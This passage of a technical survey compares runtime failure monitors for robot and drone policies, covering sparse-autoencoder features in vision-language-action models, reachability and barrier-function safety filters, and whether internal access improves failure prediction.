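| Recorded number | Weight | Usual value | Value now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Closing next", share of recent frames | 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| "Bowl grasped", share of recent frames | −3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| "Going down next", switching rate | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

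The contributions add up to 4.8. If successful frames average −3, this frame scores 1.8, and 58% of the increase comes from the early decision to close. MIND adds up the contributions of all features with the same name. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then turns the ranking and a record of the active concepts into a short note.

The division explains the alarm but doesn't necessarily explain the failure. If two features usually rise together, weight could shift from one to the other with almost no change in the score. The rankings were fairly stable, though. When Ahmed and colleagues refitted the alarm on 20 resampled sets of rollouts, the top concept stayed among the top three in a median of 90% to 95% of the refits.

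In one real OpenVLA failure, the decision to close the gripper contributed 30% and a forward movement contributed 13%. The largest contribution, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but were inactive in this failure. MIND combines those features into a single line, so an engineer can see that something is unusual but not what it is.

### Detection is about equal

Ahmed and colleagues compared the named features with a monitor that used the same labels but read the full hidden state. The false-alarm rate is in brackets.

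| ROC-AUC | Full hidden state | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 100% (2%) | 100% (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 91% (7%) | 89% (5%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 92% (7%) | 92% (5%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 98.8% (6%) | 99.1% (3%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 60% (4%) | 58% (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 63% (3%) | 72% (2%) |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 74% (13%) | 70% (13%) |
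| π0.5, real robot, cups | 61% (13%) | 60% (0%) |

On π0.5 in simulation, the named features raised half as many false alarms, but that was only about three instead of five in 88 successful rollouts. They detected 99% of the 77 failures, compared with 95%, and their median alarm came 10 steps after the onset instead of 25. The ROC-AUCs are too close to show which method is better. The monitor used a tree-based score instead of the weighted sum, so the exact division of the score among named features does not apply to the best-known result.

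As with other monitors, the length of failed rollouts may have raised the scores on OpenVLA and π0.5. Elapsed time is not an input, and MIND raised its alarms far earlier than a rule based on length alone. But with LingBot-VLA, where Ahmed and colleagues scored only the opening frames to remove the effect of length, the ROC-AUC was 58% and 72%. (Many of the pot failures happened after those frames, so no monitor could have seen them.)

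MIND mostly detects failures that have already begun. On OpenVLA, only 7% to 21% of the alarms from its combined version, which takes the highest of three scores, came before the onset of failure. For the full hidden state, the share was 29% to 38% on the Spatial and Object tasks. Ahmed and colleagues see this as a strength of MIND because it suggests that the method responds to the failure rather than to incidental differences between rollouts. That may be right, but an operator who wants a warning would prefer the earlier alarms if they were reliable. The onset can also come well after the mistake. If a gripper closes too early, for example, the failure isn't counted until most successful rollouts would have grasped the bowl.

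A better test of a warning is whether it comes while the robot can still succeed. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) restored saved simulator states from failed OpenVLA rollouts and let the policy retry four times from each. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which no retry succeeded. Up to that point, sparse features had a ROC-AUC of 71% and the full hidden state 65%, with overlapping intervals. Over all steps, the two scored 81% and 80%, so this study too found little difference in accuracy.

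Rogers and colleagues also show that catching more failures in time means more false alarms. At a low alarm threshold, 88% of failures triggered an alarm before the point of no return, but 64% of successful rollouts also triggered one at some point. At a high threshold, those rates fell to 33% and 14%.

### Eleven failures on a real robot

Ahmed and colleagues then tested MIND on a Franka arm running π0.5. In the stove task, the arm had to place a pot on a stove and then put a lid on the pot. It succeeded 8 times and failed 11 times. The best version of MIND reached a ROC-AUC of 84%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 100%. It detected 8 of the 11 failures, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm.

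The interval is so wide because 11 failures and 8 successes give only 88 pairs to rank. The 84% is also the best result from several versions. Ahmed and colleagues fixed all the versions before fitting any, but choosing the best one afterwards still favours a version that scored well by luck. The standard version scored 70%, and the combined version that did best on two sets of OpenVLA tasks scored 68%, with false alarms on three of the eight successes. On the cup-stacking task, the best version scored 70%, with an interval that included chance.

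To test whether the alarm had too few training attempts on the robot, the researchers trained the OpenVLA alarm on equally few, 11 or 14 failures and 8 successes. Its median ROC-AUC was still 86% to 100%. On the robot, training on 14 attempts instead of 6 brought no improvement. The researchers attribute the robot result to short recordings. The operator stopped a failing arm after about two seconds, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt came after the failure began, compared with 64% to 66% for OpenVLA.

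The explanation is plausible, but the OpenVLA test reduced only the data for the alarm. The autoencoder and the names still came from the full dataset, with three to four million vectors for each set of tasks, so the result doesn't show that a laboratory could build all of MIND from 19 attempts. Cutting off the simulated failures after two seconds would test the explanation more directly.

### Are the features general or memorised?

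A feature's name is useful only if it still applies in new situations, and earlier work suggested that few names would. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) classed a feature as general if it fired in short bursts across many episodes and as memorised if it stayed on in a few. They found that after training on the simulated LIBERO tasks, 97% of the features in π0.5 and 99.5% of those in OpenVLA were memorised. The figure was 89% for a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a larger and more varied set of real recordings.

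Ahmed and colleagues reply that these figures depend on the method. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector before fitting the autoencoder, and a person named the features by looking at examples. MIND fits its autoencoder to individual tokens, so a feature for the next action isn't mixed with information from hundreds of image patches. It also tests each feature's name on new episodes.

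*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) provides independent support for keeping the tokens separate. It replaced hidden states in π0.5 with reconstructions from an autoencoder that averaged the tokens for planned actions. The success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the autoencoder explained over 95% of the variation it was trained on. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. However, the effect depends on the policy, and SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, worked equally well with averaged or separate tokens.

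Swann and colleagues also concede that they probably undercounted general features. One feature fired whenever a robot grasped a lid, regardless of the lid or scene, but their classifier labelled it as memorised because it fired only once per episode and few episodes involved lids. They had trained the classifier on just 30 hand-labelled features. However, when they fitted tokens separately, with each camera image still condensed into one token, the features were harder to interpret.

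MIND's counts do not contradict the earlier finding. For each set of OpenVLA tasks, between 15 and 31 decision features and between 13 and 28 state features kept their names at new starting positions. That is at most 59 of 16,384 features, or 0.4%, about the same share that Swann and colleagues classed as general. The rest may be memorised, or they may represent things missing from the list of concepts. Ahmed and colleagues also changed the tokens, the number of features and the definition of success at once, and none of their ablations fits MIND on averaged tokens. Like Swann and colleagues, they show that useful general features exist, but they do not show that most features are general.

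A feature's label can also remain accurate while the policy replays a memorised movement. Grant and colleagues recorded hidden states from one task and inserted them into π0.5 during another. The arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of episodes, even though the scene was different. A feature labelled "gripper closing next" could be accurate throughout such a movement, whether or not there was anything to grasp.

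### What the explanation adds

MIND's notes usually match its record but often misidentify the failure. On OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about the grasp, hold, placement and motion matched the record. But the model named the right kind of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, while a mechanical rule applied to the same record got 16 right. On the real stove task, the notes were right for 3 of the 8 failures that could be checked. They often confused a lid that the robot never grasped with one that it failed to place, because features for holding the lid fired briefly in both cases. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the list of concepts lacks the stages needed to distinguish these failures.

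It is harder to check whether a failure came from a bad decision or a bad estimate of position, because simulators don't record a policy's decisions. One test would be to suppress the closing feature in rollouts that MIND diagnoses as early closures. If the diagnosis is right, many of those rollouts should then succeed. The clamping experiments changed the arm's movement, but they didn't test whether clamping could make failed attempts succeed.

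Named alarms also may not require a sparse autoencoder. MIND needs labels for every concept it names, and the same labels can train a linear classifier for each one. On the real robot, such classifiers detected the concepts from hidden states with a median ROC-AUC above 99%, including concepts for which MIND found no feature. A sparse autoencoder has a clearer advantage when engineers don't know what to look for. Rogers and colleagues used one this way and had a vision-language model describe the features linked to failure. The descriptions predicted when features would be active in new clips with an average ROC-AUC of 76%, compared with 58% for shuffled descriptions, but some were wrong.

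Nobody has yet shown that MIND's explanations help a person repair a policy or stop a robot sooner. In the test on a real arm, the operator stopped the arm without MIND's help, and Ahmed and colleagues scored the alarms on the recordings. They didn't give the explanations to an engineer to use, and they say that MIND offers no way to recover from a failure. A score that doesn't name the failure would work just as well for stopping an arm. Naming the failure could help with the next step, because an arm that missed the bowl needs a different response from one that dropped it.

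*ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park et al., 2026) provides some evidence that identifying the type of failure can help a robot recover. Its monitor uses a network trained on labelled positions to read the positions of objects from a VLA's hidden states. If the gripper rises but the object stays put, the monitor detects an empty grasp, pushes the arm back and lets the policy try again. If the arm fails in the same place twice, the monitor steers it away from that spot. This raised the success rate on altered simulated tasks from 69.6% to 74.1%. The comparison was with no recovery, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing the type of failure.

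Internal access helped more in a test of a navigation robot, but a person detected the failures. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), an operator watched for wrong turns and loops, then changed the model's hidden state to make it reason before acting. The success rate over 40 trials rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. Because the operator intervened only in runs that were already failing, the interventions were unlikely to lower the success rate, and some of those runs might have recovered with a simple restart.

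## Black-box monitors that use a model of the robot's motion

In the tests by Khatiri and colleagues, Superialist missed unsafe flights in which the drone did not hesitate. To detect such flights, a monitor can combine the obstacle's position with a model of how the drone moves. It predicts the drone's motion and checks whether a safe manoeuvre is still available. The planner can be a neural network or a hand-written algorithm, because the monitor needs no information from it except, in some cases, its commands.

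### Can the drone still stop?

The simplest way out is to brake. A drone flying at speed $v$, with a reaction delay $\tau$ and a braking deceleration $a$, needs a distance of

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A drone flying at 3 metres per second that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² covers 0.9 metres before it starts braking and 2.25 metres while braking, or 3.15 metres in all. If it must also stay 1 metre from the obstacle, the monitor has to raise the alarm when the obstacle is 4.15 metres away. With the obstacle 6 metres away, the drone can fly another 1.85 metres, or about 0.6 seconds, before the alarm is due. At 6 metres per second, the alarm distance would be 11.8 metres.

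This monitor would catch a confident approach, but only about one second before the drone came within a metre of the obstacle. That is enough time for automatic braking but not for a remote pilot to react. Khatiri and colleagues did not run such a monitor on their flights, so nobody knows how many of the confident flights it would have caught.

A monitor that checks only the distance to an obstacle can react too late. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built such a monitor for an inspection robot at nuclear sites. It stops the robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. If the robot braked at 2 m/s² and took 0.1 seconds to react, it could stop within that distance only at speeds below about 0.3 metres per second. Benjumea and colleagues proved that the monitor's logic eventually leads to a stop, but not how soon. The robot stopped in all their laboratory tests, but these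 tested detection rather than prediction, because the monitor never projects the robot's motion.

### Everywhere the vehicle could go

A reachable set contains every state a vehicle could be in after a given time, under any control inputs and disturbances the model allows. If the model is right and the set does not touch an obstacle, the vehicle cannot hit that obstacle at that time.

*Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Vehicle Models Using Bayesian Estimation and Reachability Analysis* (Chou, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2020) describes a monitor that reads only a drone's position and velocity. From these, it estimates the probability of each possible turn rate. For each rate, it looks up a reachable set computed in advance. It then adds up the probabilities of the rates whose sets touch the obstacle, which gives an upper bound on the chance of a collision, and raises an alarm when this bound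 reaches 95%.

Chou and colleagues tested the monitor on 200 segments of a real flight, adding imaginary obstacles 5 metres square. It missed none of the collisions. The table gives its false alarms by how far the drone passed from the obstacle.

| Warning time | 10 m | 20 m | 50 m | 70 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 seconds | over 99% | 46% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
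| 6 seconds | 100% | 100% | over 99% | 50% | 10% |

The drone may change its turn rate at every step, so the reachable set keeps growing and false alarms increase with the warning time. A monitor that also read the planned path would still be black-box and should have a smaller reachable set, but its prediction would then depend on the drone following its plan.

Simulating a sample of possible flights instead of computing the whole set gave almost no false alarms, but it missed many collisions. At two seconds, it missed 31% on straight segments and 58% on turns, and at six seconds it missed about 96%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because an upper bound reaches the 95% alarm level much more easily than an estimate does. A lower alarm level would have caught more collisions.

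### Staying inside a safe set

An invariant set is a set of states that the vehicle need never leave. For the braking drone, it consists of all the states with enough room to stop. A drone that has enough room now and brakes will still have enough a moment later. The room to spare, with $d$ for the distance to the obstacle and $m$ for the margin, is

$$h = d - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2a} - m$$

A function like $h$, which is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it, can serve as a control barrier function. The idea is to limit how fast $h$ may fall, so that it never drops below zero. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) gives the rule for a single step:

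$$h(\text{predicted next state}) - c \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,h(\text{current state})$$

The margin $c$ allows for errors in the model, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the vehicle may use up its room.

Suppose the drone above chooses a command ten times a second, with $\gamma = 0.2$ and $c = 0$. At 6 metres from the obstacle, $h$ is 1.85. Flying on at 3 metres per second would lower it to 1.55, which is allowed because it is above the limit of 1.48 (80% of 1.85). The next step would lower $h$ to 1.25, just above the new limit of 1.24. But at 5.4 metres, flying on would lower $h$ to 0.95, below the limit of 1.00, so the command fails the check.

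Most systems of this kind then replace the failed command with the closest one that passes, so they are filters as well as monitors. The first correction can also serve as an alarm. In the example, it comes 1.25 metres before the point where the drone must brake as hard as it can.

*A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability* (Llanes and Coogan, 2023) describes a filter for drones running PX4 that combines reachable sets with a barrier function. The filter takes each command from the main controller and simulates a backup manoeuvre in which the drone slows down and returns to its current position. Because unknown disturbances could push the drone off that path, the filter encloses all the possible outcomes in a box. It gets the box's corners from one simulation of a system with twice as many variables, which is fast enough to repeat in flight. It then makes the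 smallest change to the command that keeps the backup manoeuvre safe, or switches to the manoeuvre if no such change exists.

Llanes and Coogan had a 700-gram drone fly in a circle of half a metre radius with a spherical obstacle in the way. The obstacle's position came from a settings file, and motion-capture cameras tracked the drone's position. The filter left the commands unchanged for about ten seconds, until it predicted a collision, and then steered the drone around the obstacle. The test shows that the method can run on a small drone, but it doesn't measure how often the method fails.

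The Simplex architecture is an older way to guarantee safety without access to the planner. In it, a monitor switches control from an untrusted controller to a backup that engineers have proved safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so its method needs no internal information about either controller.

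### When braking is no escape

A monitor that relies on one backup manoeuvre can protect the robot only when that manoeuvre works. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated a car driving at 10 metres per second towards obstacles on black ice. The ice had a quarter of the normal friction, so braking took about four times the distance, and the car's friction estimate changed only after it reached the ice. Four filters that relied on braking failed in 62% to 78% of the trials. The paper's own filter simulates braking, driving on and changing lanes to either side, then chooses among the manoeuvres that stay safe. It had no failures in 100 trials.

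They also simulated a drone in a warehouse with 45 moving obstacles. Filters that could only retrace the drone's route failed in 68% to 77% of the trials. Giving the filter a choice of four directions, stopping or carrying on reduced this to 8%. With 64 directions, there were no failures, and each decision took 23 milliseconds on a laptop.

In two real flights, one with 10 moving obstacles and one with 12, a drone reached all 11 of its waypoints. The obstacles were virtual and the filter received their exact positions, so the flights tested the motion model and the computing speed but not obstacle detection.

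The filter's basic guarantee covers only a short time ahead, which was 1.5 seconds in the real flights. A drone flying into a dead end may have a safe manoeuvre now but none later. A lasting guarantee requires a manoeuvre that ends in an invariant set, such as a hover in a place that will stay clear. Engineers often cannot find such a set in advance when obstacles appear during the flight.

### When an assumption fails

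All these guarantees depend on a correct motion model, adequate sensing and disturbances within a known limit. If one of these conditions fails, the monitor usually keeps computing $h$ from the wrong numbers and may report that the robot is safe when it isn't.

Suppose a load makes the drone in the braking example 59% heavier, and the braking force stays the same. Its deceleration falls from 2 to 1.26 m/s², and it needs 4.48 metres to stop. The monitor still raises the alarm when the obstacle is 4.15 metres away, so the drone hits it.

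Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a drone that was about 59% heavier than its model, with smaller errors in other quantities. An ordinary barrier filter intervened too late, and the drone dropped below its minimum height. Their own filter kept the drone safe. It estimates the drone's true mass and five other quantities in flight, and uses a wider margin until the estimates settle. The method needs the right equations and a known range for each quantity, and a load that pushed any of them outside its range would void the guarantee.

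Sensing errors can be worse, because the monitor cannot compute a distance to an obstacle it has no record of. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places a barrier filter after a VLA. A vision-language model identifies the single most critical obstacle, and the filter encloses that obstacle and the gripper in two ellipsoids that must not overlap. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, assuming that the model identifies it correctly and that the ellipsoids enclose both objects completely. If the model identifies a milk carton but the arm is heading for a glass, the proof does not rule out a collision with the glass.

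*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and any object it holds. It uses depth sensors to map the occupied space and computes a barrier function that is zero on every obstacle's surface. In simulation, this raised the share of attempts without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2% for the VLA π0.5, and the arm also completed more tasks. The guarantee against collisions holds only if the map covers the obstacles fully and the arm follows the commanded joint speeds closely. Presumably, at least one of these conditions failed in the 8.8% of attempts that still had a collision.

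An engineer can widen the assumed limits to allow for larger errors, but the monitor then raises more false alarms, as in Chou and colleagues' test at longer warning times.

### Tasks that go wrong without a collision

An arm that gently places a cup on the wrong shelf, or stops halfway through a task, never comes near the edge of its safe set. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work of this kind concentrates on goals such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, rather than on whether the vehicle can still complete its mission.

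Relying on geometry alone can also obstruct a task. A barrier around every object would keep the gripper away from the bowl it has to pick up, so Hu and colleagues need a model that reads the instruction.

A monitor can predict a failed task if engineers include the task in its model. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (Nenchev and Sotiriadis, 2026) does this for a patrol robot, treating its navigation software as a black box. Each zone of the building has an uncertainty score that falls while the robot observes the zone and rises while the robot is elsewhere. The patrol fails if any score exceeds a limit.

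In the paper's worked example, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second patrols two zones. An unobserved zone's score can grow by 15% per second, and the limit is 4. From the centre of the first zone, the robot needs four seconds to reach a point from which it can observe the second, whose score could grow by 75% in that time. If the second zone's score is above 2.29 when the robot sets off, the robot may arrive too late. A monitor that models the robot's motion can raise the alarm at that point, but a simple threshold monitor would raise it only when the score reached 4.

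Nenchev and Sotiriadis compute a separate invariant set for each zone, because a joint set quickly becomes too large. In their example, computing the two separate sets took 5.8 seconds, while computing the joint set took 3,319 seconds. They also prove that checking the zones separately is equivalent to checking them jointly, with no false alarms and no misses.

However, the proof defines the set so that the robot must stay inside it whatever velocity it chooses. Taken literally, this definition excludes every state, because the robot could drive out of the room or stay away from a zone forever. The published sets are not empty, so the program presumably stops the calculation early or uses the more common definition, which requires only one suitable velocity.

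With the common definition, separate checks can miss a failure. Suppose the robot is midway between the two zones and both scores are 3.0. It can reach either zone in two seconds, by which time the scores could have risen to 3.97, so each check passes. But the robot cannot reach both zones in time, so one score could exceed the limit whichever way it goes.

The monitor worked in a labyrinth with ten zones. A real robot loitered in some zones and neglected two others, and the monitor raised alarms for the neglected zones before their scores reached the limit. Three trials gave similar results, and each check took 0.3 milliseconds. The monitor raised no false alarms, but the evaluation describes only a patrol that failed, so this is little evidence that it would avoid false alarms on patrols that succeed. The monitor also has no model of moving obstacles and would not warn of a collision with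 one.

### A new planner or a new vehicle

These calculations don't use the planner's design. Llanes and Coogan note that a user can replace the main controller with any other, and both VLA filters work on π0.5 without retraining it. A new planner must issue the same kind of command, or an engineer must convert its commands. A planner that flies the drone faster or closer to obstacles may cause more alarms, but the motion model stays valid and there is no statistical threshold to reset. The reason to expect easy transfer to new planners comes more from the equations than from tests, since both VLA filters were built around the same policy.

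A new vehicle needs a new motion model and sometimes a new backup manoeuvre. An aeroplane, for example, cannot stop and hover as a quadcopter can. The model may also need detailed knowledge of the machine. Kim and colleagues' monitor treats the planner as a black box, but it depends on the internals of everything below the planner. For their real drone, they simulated the low-level flight controller, the limits of the rotors and the 0.02-second response of the motors.

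The work varies with the machine. For an arm, much of it involves joint geometry, which manufacturers usually publish. For the patrol robot, a different top speed would mean recomputing the invariant sets, which would take about 19 to 26 minutes for all ten zones at 111 to 154 seconds each. A new building would also need a new map and new zones.

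## Whether deeper access gives better or cheaper predictions

Khatiri and colleagues argue that a monitor inside the planner would predict unsafe flight better but less efficiently. A simple argument supports the first claim. A monitor that reads both the planner's waypoints and the internal state they are computed from can ignore the internal state and do what a black-box monitor does, so extra access can't hurt a monitor that makes perfect use of its data. But real monitors learn from a few hundred rollouts, and some do worse with hidden states than without them.

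### What an ideal observer gains

Let $Y$ record whether a flight ends unsafe, $W$ all the waypoints so far, and $Z$ all the planner's internal states so far. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the outcome in bits. The mutual information

$$I(Y;W) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid W)$$

is the average amount by which seeing $W$ reduces that uncertainty. Seeing $Z$ as well can only add to it:

$$I(Y;Z,W) = I(Y;W) + I(Y;Z \mid W) \;\ge\; I(Y;W)$$

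The data-processing inequality goes further. It says that the internal states alone are at least as informative as the waypoints:

$$I(Y;Z) \ge I(Y;W)$$

This holds if an observer who already knows $Z$ learns nothing more about the outcome from the waypoints $W$. A planner that computes $W$ from $Z$ by a fixed rule meets that condition.

In an invented example, 100 flights have identical waypoints up to the moment of prediction, and 20 of them end unsafely. The planner's path search scores each candidate path. A white-box monitor compares the two best scores and flags a flight when they are close.

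| | Ends unsafe | Stays safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Large margin | 4 | 71 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The white-box monitor has a precision of 16/25, or 64%, and a recall of 16/20, or 80%. The waypoints don't help tell unsafe flights from safe ones, so a monitor that reads only them must treat all 100 flights alike. It can raise an alarm in every flight, with a precision of 20%, or in none. The margin removes 0.26 of the initial 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether a flight is unsafe, and the waypoints remove none.

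### Limits of the argument

Sampling noise can break the condition behind the data-processing inequality. π0 and similar policies start each action chunk from random numbers, which affect what the robot does next. If a monitor reads a hidden state that does not depend on those numbers, the chunk contains information that the hidden state lacks. For example, VLA-FAIL computes its feature distance from one fixed noise sample, so the score is the same whether the robot has drawn a good chunk or a bad one. A monitor that also reads the chunk avoids this problem.

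The two observers must also have data from the same period. A policy without memory computes each hidden state from the current input alone, so the latest state need not contain the previous chunk of actions. A monitor that reads only that state may therefore be unable to measure how much the plan has changed, while a black-box monitor that stores the previous chunk can.

The same inequality also limits what a white-box monitor can add. A deterministic network computes its hidden states from its inputs $X$, so

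$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;Z) \ge I(Y;W)$$

A black-box monitor may read the same camera images, instruction and robot measurements that such a network receives. In principle, the network's hidden states add no information to these inputs, but they make the relevant information easier to extract. In the example above, a monitor trained on enough flights could recover the cost margin from the drone's depth images. Bhardwaj and colleagues came close to this on a robot arm with a readout from a general vision-language model, which scored only five points below a readout from the policy itself.

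Some facts are unavailable to both observers. A gust that arrives after the prediction is in neither the waypoints nor the planner's memory. Sometimes the missing fact already exists but isn't visible. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on judging from recordings whether robots had completed their tasks. None exceeded a balanced accuracy of 60% on assembly tasks in which success depended on contact between parts. The models may have been poor judges, but the contact may also not be visible in many of those recordings. If it isn't, the hidden states of a policy that works from similar images would lack that information too.

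### Why a real detector can do worse with more data

Navasardyan and colleagues also cropped each recording to the region that decides the outcome, which improved their strongest model by 2.4 percentage points without retraining. Cropping adds no information, so it could not help an ideal observer, but a real model makes fewer mistakes when it has less to search through.

A detector trained on hidden states can easily overfit, because it has many inputs and few training examples. OpenVLA's hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, so the first layer of SAFE's MLP has about a million weights. In *SAFE*, the simulated training set for each policy on LIBERO-10 had only 210 rollouts, 30 from each of seven tasks. OpenVLA succeeds 53.7% of the time, so about 97 of those rollouts were failures. π0 succeeds 85.2% of the time, which leaves about 31 failures. With one hidden state per rollout, a flat boundary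 in 4,096 dimensions can almost always separate 210 points perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore no evidence that the detector can predict failures in new rollouts. Gu and colleagues penalised large weights to reduce this overfitting.

Hidden states also describe the scene, which can predict failure in ways that don't carry over to new tasks. On one of the simulated robots in the same study, the policy succeeded in 50% of attempts to open a drawer, 80% of attempts to close one and 40% of attempts to put an apple in one. A detector that only recognised the task and used that task's failure rate as its score would reach a ROC-AUC of 68% with all three tasks pooled, without detecting anything about the robot's behaviour. On a new task, it would score 50%, no better than chance.

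Recognising the task cannot fully explain the weaker results on new tasks. On the real arm, every task had 30 successes and 30 failures, so recognising the task did not help predict failure, yet the ROC-AUC of SAFE's MLP was about 23 points lower on new tasks than on training tasks. The MLP must have learned other details that did not transfer, such as what a failure looks like with a particular object.

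ActProbe keeps only two numbers per decision, which discards nearly all the information in the action chunks but leaves its small network much less to memorise. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of rollouts per task from 50 to 200, ActProbe improved more than SAFE's MLP did on tasks from training. If ActProbe's advantage came only from a shortage of data, SAFE should catch up as the training set grows. Their explanation is that more rollouts mainly refine a boundary SAFE has already found, while ActProbe keeps learning finer patterns. Even 200 rollouts per task may be too few to train a million weights, but the result suggests that predictors using hidden states need more than a little extra data.

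### One detector, three scores

Three studies tested SAFE's detectors on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks with the same two policies, and their results differ by up to 21 points.

| ROC-AUC on unseen tasks | *SAFE* | Francis-Meretzki and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SAFE's MLP | 73.5% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| OpenVLA, SAFE's LSTM | 72.5% | 69.0% | 55.9% |
| π0, SAFE's MLP | 73.3% | 79.8% | 58.9% |
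| π0, SAFE's LSTM | 71.1% | 65.0% | 59.2% |

With π0, the MLP leads the LSTM by 2 points in the first study and by 15 in the second, but trails it slightly in the third. A reader of only one of these studies could not tell how unstable the order is.

One cause is that the studies score different portions of each rollout. The first two stop every rollout of a task at the length of the shortest one, whereas Huang and colleagues score the first quarter of each rollout. This choice can change a result more than the choice of detector. In Huang and colleagues' earlier round of experiments, ActProbe scored 73% to 80% on the first quarter of each rollout and 88% to 99% on whole rollouts.

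The choice of unseen tasks also affects the scores. *SAFE* averages over three random choices, and the MLP's score with π0 had a standard deviation of 11.9 points across them. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used 21 choices, so their averages should be more stable. The 6.5-point gap between the first two studies is about what chance alone could produce.

Different studies also use the name logpZO for different monitors. The original measures how unfamiliar the observations are. In *SAFE*, logpZO receives hidden states, and its score is the difference between one network fitted to successes and another fitted to failures. Huang and colleagues give it sequences of actions and list it as black-box. On unseen tasks with π0, it scores 73.2% in *SAFE* and 58.3% in Huang and colleagues' study. Seligmann and colleagues tried another version, on features computed from their fixed noise sample.

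Developers also tune their own monitors more thoroughly than their competitors'. For the tests on SimplerEnv, Gu and colleagues searched 192 combinations of settings for SAFE's MLP, covering the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the way to combine hidden states. They searched only two for STAC. Choosing the settings on held-out rollouts from training tasks was good practice, but the larger search still favours SAFE. Huang and colleagues ran SAFE with its default settings on new policies, but compared sets of input signals for ActProbe on both seen and unseen tasks before settling on two. They had therefore seen results on the unseen tasks before they finished designing ActProbe.

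Even within one team's results on one set of rollouts, the ranking of methods can depend on the measure. With X-VLA in simulation, the chunk-consistency half of VLA-FAIL scored 96% on the precision-recall measure, compared with 87% for the feature distance. But the feature distance raised alarms earlier, with a detection time of 0.20 against 0.27.

According to Navasardyan and colleagues, their study was the first to score failure detectors across independently collected datasets under one protocol. It used 2,197 recordings from 14 sources. The five models built specifically to detect robot failures all did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. These models judge finished attempts, so the result does not directly apply to runtime monitors. It does show that a good score on a developer's own data can be a poor guide to performance on other data.

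### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test of whether deeper access helps would use the same rollouts, unseen tasks and labels for every monitor, and score them all at the same moment. It would also give each monitor the same kind of network, the same training loss and the same amount of tuning. If it compared alarms, it would set every threshold by the same method. ActProbe reports an average lead of 12.7% in combined accuracy and timeliness, but its comparison doesn't meet this last condition because ActProbe uses a constant threshold and the other monitors use one that changes with time.

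Finally, the test would add access in steps, comparing a monitor that uses only the outputs with one that uses both the outputs and the hidden states. The information argument applies to the second monitor, but not necessarily to one that replaces the outputs with a condensed hidden state, which may gain some information and lose some.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues come closest to controlling for differences in training. They trained recurrent networks on token probabilities and on hidden states, using the same rollouts and the same two losses. The best hidden-state monitor beat the best token-probability monitor by 10 to 11 points on real robot arms, but comparing matched pairs of monitors gave a different result.

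| ROC-AUC on unseen tasks | Standard loss: probabilities | Standard loss: hidden states | Temporal-difference loss: probabilities | Temporal-difference loss: hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 72.3% | 69.0% | 72.7% | 65.1% |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 54.4% | 68.1% | 70.2% | 64.3% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 82.5% | 85.9% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 67.1% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 70.8% |
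| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 53.3% | 56.7% | 57.4% | 68.4% |
| Average | 65.9% | 69.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |

With the standard loss, monitors that read hidden states score four points higher on average than monitors that read token probabilities, but the two are level with the temporal-difference loss. The large lead for hidden states on the WidowX arm came from SAFE's MLP with its original loss, which has no counterpart among the token-probability monitors. A lead of 11 points remains only on the Franka arm, and only with one of the two losses. For UniVLA, changing the loss improved the token-probability monitor by 16 points, more than access to hidden states improved prediction in any row.

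Token probabilities can give better predictions than SAFE here without contradicting the data-processing inequality. OpenVLA computes each token's probabilities from that token's own hidden state, but SAFE condenses the hidden states of all the tokens into one vector, which can lose information that the separate probabilities preserve.

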